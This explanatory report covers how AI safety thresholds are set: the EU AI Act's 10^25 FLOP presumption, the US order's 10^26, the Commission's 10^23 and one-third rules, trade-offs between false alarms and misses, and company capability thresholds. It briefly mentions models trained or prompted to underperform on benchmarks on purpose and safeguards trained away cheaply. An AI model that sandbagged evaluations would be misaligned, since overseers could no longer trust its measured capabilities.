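# How default thresholds and reference values for AI safety are set, revised and treated as authoritative

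## What is a default threshold, and which ones does AI safety use?

A default threshold is a published figure that people use unless they have a reason not to. Much of the rule-making in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, depends on such figures. Lawmakers have to specify which models a law covers, developers who promise stronger safeguards for dangerous models have to specify how dangerous a model must be to require them, and testers need a score at which a system passes.

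The best-known example comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, which has rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, if its training compute, the total number of operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The developer then takes on extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A single chip would therefore need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold. Developers reach it in months by running thousands of chips at once.

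### Threshold, reference value, default, proxy

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule". The regulator compares a measured quantity with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds that value gets more scrutiny. Exceeding it may also trigger a duty or a decision, such as whether to release a model.

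A reference value is a published figure that people compare a system against, such as the average human score on the same test. It becomes a threshold when someone writes a rule that attaches a consequence to it. For example, an average human score of 70% becomes a threshold if a rule requires an outside audit of any system that scores higher.

A default is the value that applies unless someone shows a reason to use another. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a default because a developer can rebut the presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk. If the developer's argument succeeds, the exception covers only that model, and the threshold stays the same for everyone else until the European Commission, the EU's executive, amends it.

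A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure. Nobody can directly measure a model's potential for harm, so regulators count the arithmetic operations used to train it.

### From evidence to consequence

According to Heim and Koessler, policymakers who regulate general-purpose models face five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric to identify those models by, at what value of the metric the risk starts, and what to require of models above that value. To answer them, policymakers use assumptions to connect evidence about a risk to something measurable, choose a number, and set a consequence for whoever passes it.

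The evidence for the EU's figure consists mainly of scaling laws, the observed pattern that language models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict text. The assumptions are that smaller errors bring greater capabilities and that greater capabilities bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, say that none of these correlations is perfect and that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. These imperfections compound. If each of the three links (compute to prediction, prediction to capability, capability to risk) had a correlation of 0.8, which would be high, and the errors at each link were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, since nobody has measured the last link well enough to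 put a number on it.

Legislators probably picked the number to match the most advanced models of the time. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. For models below the threshold, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists only technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A German trade-press article, *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, describes this difference as a change of regime rather than a gradual increase, which seems right. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market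 access*.

A loose correlation can therefore lead to a large fine through Article 51(2), which states the threshold and the presumption but not the reasoning behind them.

### Five kinds of number

The figures used in AI safety serve different purposes, and the table gives one example of each kind. Developers usually describe capability thresholds in words, so the number in that row is hypothetical, as are the two below it.

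| Kind | What it settles | Example | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope trigger | Which models a rule covers | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Extra duties under the EU AI Act |
| Capability threshold | Which abilities call for stronger safeguards | Hypothetical: the model can exploit half the flaws in a set of test programs | The developer adds safeguards before release |
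| Pass mark | Whether a system does well enough in a test | Hypothetical: harmful answers to at most 1% of test prompts | The system passes or fails |
| Reference comparator | What a score means | Hypothetical: a human baseline of 70% on the same test | Nothing, until a rule refers to it |
| Outcome definition | Which harms count as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, as in California's frontier AI law | Developers know which scenarios to plan for |

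Other industries use the same kinds of numbers. For example, US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. This limit is a pass mark, so a toy fails if a laboratory test finds more lead than that.

Scope triggers and capability thresholds both sort models by how worrying they are, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives them different roles. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast but is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, so the paper recommends using it only as a first filter. Capabilities take more work to test but track risk more closely, so the paper recommends using capability tests to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. A model that exceeds the compute trigger would therefore be examined more closely, but would not need more safeguards on that basis alone.

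The same paper describes another kind of limit, the risk threshold, which AI safety mostly lacks. Such a threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit covers both severity and likelihood. The outcome definition in the table sets how many deaths make a catastrophe, but not what chance of 50 deaths would be too high. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues could find no AI company with a clear risk threshold. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them base these on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. Companies understandably chose capabilities, since estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that the paper advises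 against making any decision on them alone.

### False alarms and misses

Risk mostly rises gradually, but a threshold sorts systems into two groups. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP is practically the same as one trained with just over it, but only the larger one brings the extra duties. If the threshold is set on a proxy for risk, some less risky systems will also score higher than riskier ones.

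In an invented example, ten AI systems were trained with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 15, 30, 50 and 90 × 10^24 FLOP of compute. The systems at 4, 12, 30 and 90 are dangerous, and the other six are harmless. The system at 4 used little compute, but its developer trained it on unusually well-chosen biological data. The developer of the system at 50 wasted a lot of compute. A regulator who sees only the compute figures has to set a threshold. A false alarm is a harmless system above the threshold, and a miss is a dangerous one below it.

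| Threshold (FLOP) | Systems above it | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the line removes false alarms and adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting gets rid of both. To see why, look at the harmless system at 50 and the dangerous one at 12: any line low enough to catch the 12 also catches the 50. One such pair is enough to rule out a perfect cut-off, and with a crude proxy there will be many. (A perfect measure of risk would remove these errors, but someone would still have to decide how much risk counts as dangerous, and people who would have drawn that line elsewhere would go on seeing mistakes.)

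The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is more than twice as bad, the lowest threshold does the least total harm. If it is between one and two times as bad, 10^25 does, and if it is less bad, the highest threshold does. People who agree on every fact about the ten systems can still want different thresholds because they weigh the errors differently, and more data on the systems would not settle their disagreement.

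Real proposals differ in the same way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP. It argued that the present threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator can properly examine only a limited number. Heim and Koessler describe the opposite choice, setting the threshold below the most advanced models, as a very cautious approach that adds a margin of safety but imposes needless burden.

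A regulator can soften this trade-off by requiring little of developers who cross a crude threshold. If they only have to submit a notification and run some tests, a false alarm does little harm, so the threshold can be set low. Another way is to use two thresholds. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, which leaves a wide range in between for judgement.

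The AI Act has a correction for each type of error. For false alarms, developers can rebut the presumption, so those with the harmless systems at 15 and 50 could apply to be exempted. But Erben and colleagues point out that a developer who must notify the Commission before training starts will struggle to prove anything about a model that does not exist yet. For misses, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so it could bring in the dangerous system at 4, but only if somebody notices that system.

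### Why regulators still want defaults

Despite all this, few regulators drop the number and judge each model on its merits, and the EU's data protection law shows part of the reason. It requires an impact assessment from anyone who processes personal data "on a large scale" and leaves the member states to define how large that is. Heim and Koessler note that the states chose different thresholds. A company that operates in several of them has to check separately in each one whether it needs an assessment.

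A fixed number lets people know in advance whether a rule applies to them. A developer can estimate training compute while it is still planning the budget, but it gets test results only after training and can see the effects on the public only after release. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a regulator can hardly expect a developer to follow rules about training data if the developer learns only after release that the rules applied to it.

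Defaults are also easy to apply, at least when the measured quantity is a simple one. For most current language models, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) active at each step and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a much more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Both figures are well over the EU's threshold. Testing the same model for dangerous capabilities would require specialists, who might well disagree about the result, and could only be done once the model was finished. With a simple first filter, most models don't need that testing. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) fairly describes compute thresholds as "simple and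 clean, albeit imprecise".

A shared threshold also lets outsiders compare developers, and the companies that rent out computing power can help to confirm the figures without seeing how a model works. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that a policy can have no effect if each company alone decides whether it is covered. Fixing the number beforehand also guards against motivated reasoning, since a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count this protection among the main arguments for setting limits early, but they also note that a fixed limit gives people a reason to produce estimates that fall just under it.

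None of this justifies a particular number, or using compute as the only metric. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone. They would choose metrics to suit the purpose of the rule, such as head-count or revenue to shield start-ups, or test results to prevent misuse. They also want regulators to be able to change both the metric and the value. But a threshold that changes often is harder to plan around, which weakens the first advantage of a default. Erben and colleagues found this problem when they considered tying the EU's threshold automatically to the largest known training run. The threshold would keep up with the technology, but a developer starting to plan a model could no longer be sure whether the model would end up above or below it.

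## How were the training-compute thresholds chosen?

Governments have mostly settled on three figures for training compute. A 2023 US executive order used 10^26 FLOP, the EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and the European Commission later chose 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose. All three are powers of ten, and there seems to be a published calculation only for the last.

### Counting the operations

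A large training run involves far too many operations to log each one, so developers estimate the total. One method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and uses the formula 6 × N × D from the previous section. To process one token, a model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, which adds four more operations and explains the 6. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

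6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate the tokens in a passage to each other, which grows with the length of the passage. This omission hardly matters for Llama, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, but it would matter for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

The other method starts from the hardware, with the developer multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the share of the rated speed that the chips actually achieve. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each rated at close to 10^15 operations per second, and language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other's results. At 40%, Meta's chips would have needed about 67 days to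 perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that such runs usually take. But the result depends heavily on that percentage. Over the same 67 days, the chips would perform 1.9 × 10^25 operations at 20% and 5.7 × 10^25 at 60%.

For 23 models with enough published detail to try both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds, but it matters to a developer close to one of them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow any method the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer whose run used 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold, could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith and fall below it. Erben and colleagues had suggested requiring both estimates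 and taking their geometric mean, which would have reduced the possible error.

Deciding which compute to count is hard because developers run experiments that fail, write training data with other models and merge several models into one. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Failed experiments don't count. If a developer passes on the abilities of a large "parent" model to a smaller one, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count towards the smaller model's total either. Two small models of equal ability can therefore have very different totals if one developer started from scratch and the other distilled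 a larger model.

Experts disagree about these rules. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate most machine-written training data, since other developers could reuse that data just as they reuse human writing, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists generating such data among the activities to count. The EU set the 10^25 threshold before it had worked out in detail what compute to count. The number was already in the Act when it took effect, about a year before the Commission published its detailed rules in July 2025.

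### 10^26 in the American order

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government on their plans, security and safety tests. The order defined these models by their dangerous abilities. An annotated copy by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, lists two of them: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

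A company can't easily tell whether its model has such abilities. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to work out a technical definition. Until then, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer had used "primarily biological sequence data" (strings of letters that describe DNA, RNA and proteins). The order contains no explanation for either number.

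The order's drafters seem to have aimed its thresholds at the next generation of models and machines, so that the government would hear about them early. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in a month at 40%. According to Erben and colleagues, xAI built the first cluster with 100,000 H100 chips, which is about that size, in Memphis in July 2024. Early notice is a sensible purpose for a reporting rule, but it doesn't explain why a model should become useful to a weapon-maker at 10^26 operations and not at a fifth of that.

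The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, probably because biological models were much smaller. It too was near the frontier of its field when the drafters set it. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found one model clearly above the threshold: xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap. It had 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which by the same formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Compute for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so many of their successors could have crossed it within about a year.

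Epoch AI also found a gap in the lower threshold, which covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included large protein and gene databases. The lower threshold probably did not apply to it, because most of its training data was ordinary text. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases and still meet neither threshold. It might well contain more biological knowledge than a specialised model that had to be reported.

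President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the decree under South Korea's AI law reportedly use its larger threshold, 10^26. If later drafters took the figure from the order, their agreement adds no evidence that it is the right one.

### 10^25 in the AI Act

The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that meets it one year may not meet it two years later. The Act uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a proxy for it. The Act's preamble explains why compute is a relevant measure, but not why the threshold should be 10^25.

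The order of events suggests that the 10^25 figure was not based on a detailed technical study. The European Parliament and the member states reached their final agreement in December 2023. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, began an internal study of the technical side of the rules on general-purpose models only after that, and concluded that more scientific work was needed. Erben and colleagues, who wrote their report for the JRC as part of this further work, could say only that legislators "likely" meant the figure to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. The JRC had been advising on the Act since 2020, so experts working for it would presumably have cited a written derivation if one existed.

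The most advanced publicly known model during the negotiations was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. OpenAI didn't publish its training compute, but Erben and colleagues cite an outside report that the company used about 25,000 A100 chips. At 1.9 × 10^20 operations per chip per week, the figure from the previous section, the cluster could perform about 4.8 × 10^24 operations a week at its rated speed. If it ran for three months at 40% of that speed, it would have performed about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The lowest assumptions, two months at 20%, give about 8 × 10^24, and the highest, four months at 60%, give 5 × 10^25.

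So a threshold of 10^25 would very probably have covered GPT-4, while 10^26 would have been too high even on the highest estimate of its training compute. For a legislator who wanted the law to apply to the best-known model of the day and few others, 10^25 was the obvious power of ten to choose. This inference from dates and arithmetic fits the "likely" in the JRC report but doesn't prove what the negotiators had in mind.

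The United States and the European Union chose different thresholds within a few months of each other, partly because the American one was above all existing models and the European one was just below the best of them. The American threshold was ten times higher, but the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the gap amounted to about a year and a half of growth.

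### 10^23 and the one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 define which models are general-purpose and therefore fall under this part of the Act. The Commission decided that it could not list the tasks such a model must be able to do, so it relied on a line in the Act's preamble that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. It then estimated the compute used to train models of about that size and published the estimates for eight widely used models, without naming them.

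| Model | Parameters | Training data or chip time | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | 10^23 |
| C (language) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
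| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The Commission concluded from this list that 10^23 FLOP is typical. A model should normally count as general-purpose if it was trained with more compute than that and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

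Anyone can check the Commission's written reasoning, which is looser than the neat result suggests. The estimates differ by a factor of almost nine. Model A has the most parameters on the list but falls below the threshold, while model C is above it with fewer than the billion parameters specified in the preamble. The middle of the list is nearer 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP under the 6 × N × D formula only after about 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The calculation therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "a large amount of data", which the Commission based on what commercial developers were doing in 2025.

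The choice of models mattered even more. The AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, consulted the public on a first version in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). That version proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains in a footnote that it removed several models below 10^23 from its earlier list because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That decision is defensible, since the Act's duties fall on whoever puts a model on the market. But it raised the threshold tenfold for a reason unrelated to whether the smaller models can perform a wide range of tasks, which is the test in the legal definition.

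The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Under a separate rule, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. It gives a good reason for using a fraction instead of a fixed amount. Training a large model on a given quantity of new text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text, so a fixed limit would treat the two unequally. For the size of the fraction, the Commission says only that it expects such a modification to change the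 model significantly, and it doesn't explain in the guidelines why it chose a third rather than a tenth or a half.

The available evidence suggests that a third of the original training compute is a high threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for an entire model with systemic risk. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the original training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning, which is a quarter of the compute used in the first stage. An outside company that turned DeepSeek's earlier model into R1, one of the most discussed models of 2025, with the same later training would have stayed under the limit.

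Some important changes need very little compute. In the annotated order, Paul Scharre of CNAS points out that anyone with access to a model can often train away its safeguards for a few hundred dollars. Such a change could raise the risk a great deal while using far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission admits that few modifications may meet its criterion now and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

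Under the rule, if a company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, its limit is also changed, to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is only a quarter of the limit for a company that knows the figure.

It is unclear whether the Commission has revised the guidelines since. At the start of May 2026, its official page listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which could be a new version or a mistake for 18 July 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a press report that listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

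### How well compute predicts what a model can do

A compute threshold at any value is useful only if compute correlates with ability. The best evidence that it does is the scaling laws described in the previous section. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's data on the training compute and log-perplexity of 231 language models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and it clearly falls as training compute rises. The larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the improvement probably comes from better data and methods. The relationship is regular enough for developers to forecast a model's error before they train it.

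The link between prediction and useful ability is weaker. Erben and colleagues find that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks. That correlation is enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), but compute doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task. This is a problem for a safety rule because regulators worry much more about particular tasks, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, than about average performance.

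Defenders of compute have a strong practical argument, which is that the alternatives are worse at the moment when the regulator needs them. By the last two weeks before a run starts, a developer has a good estimate of its compute. Benchmark scores come too late for that, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose. The cost of training in dollars is known early, but somebody has to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count, and the price of a given amount of compute falls by about a quarter each year. (At the prices in one estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million.)

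The same report describes how the link has weakened, mostly because of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions or to reason. This stage can add a lot of ability for little compute. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on machine-written mathematics problems, using about 2% of the compute of its original training. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68%. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score around 80% on that test. The gain was narrow, since small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of large ones, but a threshold should catch even a narrow gain if it is in a dangerous subject.

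Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, add a second difficulty. OpenAI's o1 and its successors do better when they use more compute on each question. This inference compute, used after training, doesn't count towards any of the thresholds. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a rule for developers, because it is mostly users who decide how much to use. That division of responsibility is reasonable, but two models with the same training compute can still differ widely in what they can do for a user with a large budget.

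The same threshold also means something different over time, because developers learn to get more out of each operation and 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model every year. The authors say they would probably have made different recommendations if they had written the report a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared.

In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification, and that a fixed number will soon be out of date. Erben and colleagues respond to each objection but concede a good deal. On whether the numbers are arbitrary, they agree that regulators should explain their reasoning, and they offer no derivation of either figure. They defend a narrower use of compute, which is to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models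 at a given time so that a regulator can examine them closely.

This answer is a reasonable defence of compute as a metric, but it doesn't justify 10^25, because a threshold fixed in 2023 does not keep identifying the top twenty. Compute can be used to rank the models of a single year even if it doesn't mark the point where danger begins. The same compute produces more ability than it used to, but this doesn't affect the ranking as long as the improvement reaches all developers at about the same time. The evidence from the 231 models supports a ranking much better than it supports any fixed level of risk.

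Even the ranking would fail if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Erben and colleagues accept that this would make compute thresholds useless for prevention. In 2025 they saw no sign of it, because the largest training runs were still growing, but DeepSeek-R1 shows how it could happen. A company with a base model trained on 7 × 10^24 FLOP could make it far more capable by adding reasoning training in the same proportion as DeepSeek did. The total would be about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's threshold.

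## How are thresholds for dangerous capabilities set?

A compute threshold misses a dangerous ability that a developer adds with little extra compute after the main training run, so the largest AI companies also look for such abilities directly. Each has published a safety framework that contains its capability thresholds and the safeguards it promises for models that cross them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that their thresholds differ in scope and precision, with limited justification for any of them. Companies mostly use numbers later, when they decide whether a particular model fits the wording of a threshold.

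### From a threat to a description

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that would have been impossible with the tools of 2021 and would be either immediate or beyond remedy. It currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In the 2025 revision, it stopped tracking persuasion, which didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear risks to a research list, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

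For each risk area, OpenAI writes a threat model (who might cause the harm and how) and identifies the abilities that would make that harm much more likely. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of danger, and the safeguards must then be in place during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

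The table paraphrases the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
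| Biological and chemical | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of one without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause one far worse than COVID-19 |
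| AI research | High: worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Doubles the rate of AI progress, plausibly through automation |

The three companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, which they all describe in terms of help for people with modest skills or resources. They differ on the upper threshold. Google DeepMind doesn't have one, and OpenAI has one but has published no tests that would show when a model reaches it.

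Another difference is that OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern what a model can do, which a tester can try out, while Google DeepMind's concern the harm that would follow, which someone has to estimate. A model that automates attacks on well-defended companies would therefore be High at OpenAI, but it could stay below Google DeepMind's threshold if Google DeepMind's analysts expected defenders to stop most of the attacks.

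For biological threats, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools people had in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, the comparison includes gains from earlier models. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous one, every model might add too little to cross the threshold, however much help the whole series gave.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. That version matched capability levels with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

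The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy's main chapters now cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with rules for outside review. An appendix contains notes on the old safety levels.

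Anthropic also removed cyberattacks from its list of thresholds in version 3.0, though it continued to test its models for cyber abilities. In version 2.2, it had named the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated attacks as a possible danger but said the exact threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present", and version 3.0 did not settle the question.

Two models released in April 2026 showed the practical difference. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a restricted access programme. By Anterola and colleagues' reading, Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but nothing in Anthropic's policy took effect because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still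 add safeguards voluntarily.

For biological weapons, Anthropic kept both thresholds but stopped specifying in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed them. The policy instead calls for "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore makes the decision after the product is finished, in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

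Anthropic also changed its baseline for AI research. Up to version 3.0 of its policy, it compared the rate of progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024. By version 3.2, in April, it compared the rate with what it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". The new baseline is more relevant, but Anthropic has to estimate it because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

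### How a description becomes a number

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies with human participants. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. The company's leadership can reject the committee's recommendations.

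OpenAI applied this procedure to its Critical cyber threshold in 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The announcement cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. This was less than the halt it had promised for a Critical model, but it had not yet decided that Astra was one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after more tests, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported in August that the company was already preparing another version of the framework.

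Published capability scores depend on decisions that readers can easily overlook. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15. It scores 75% by OpenAI's method and 60% if refusals count as failures, so it would exceed an indicative threshold of 70% only by OpenAI's method. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and Martino Lena accepts that it is defensible, but objects that OpenAI presents it as part of the method when it is a judgement about which error is worse.

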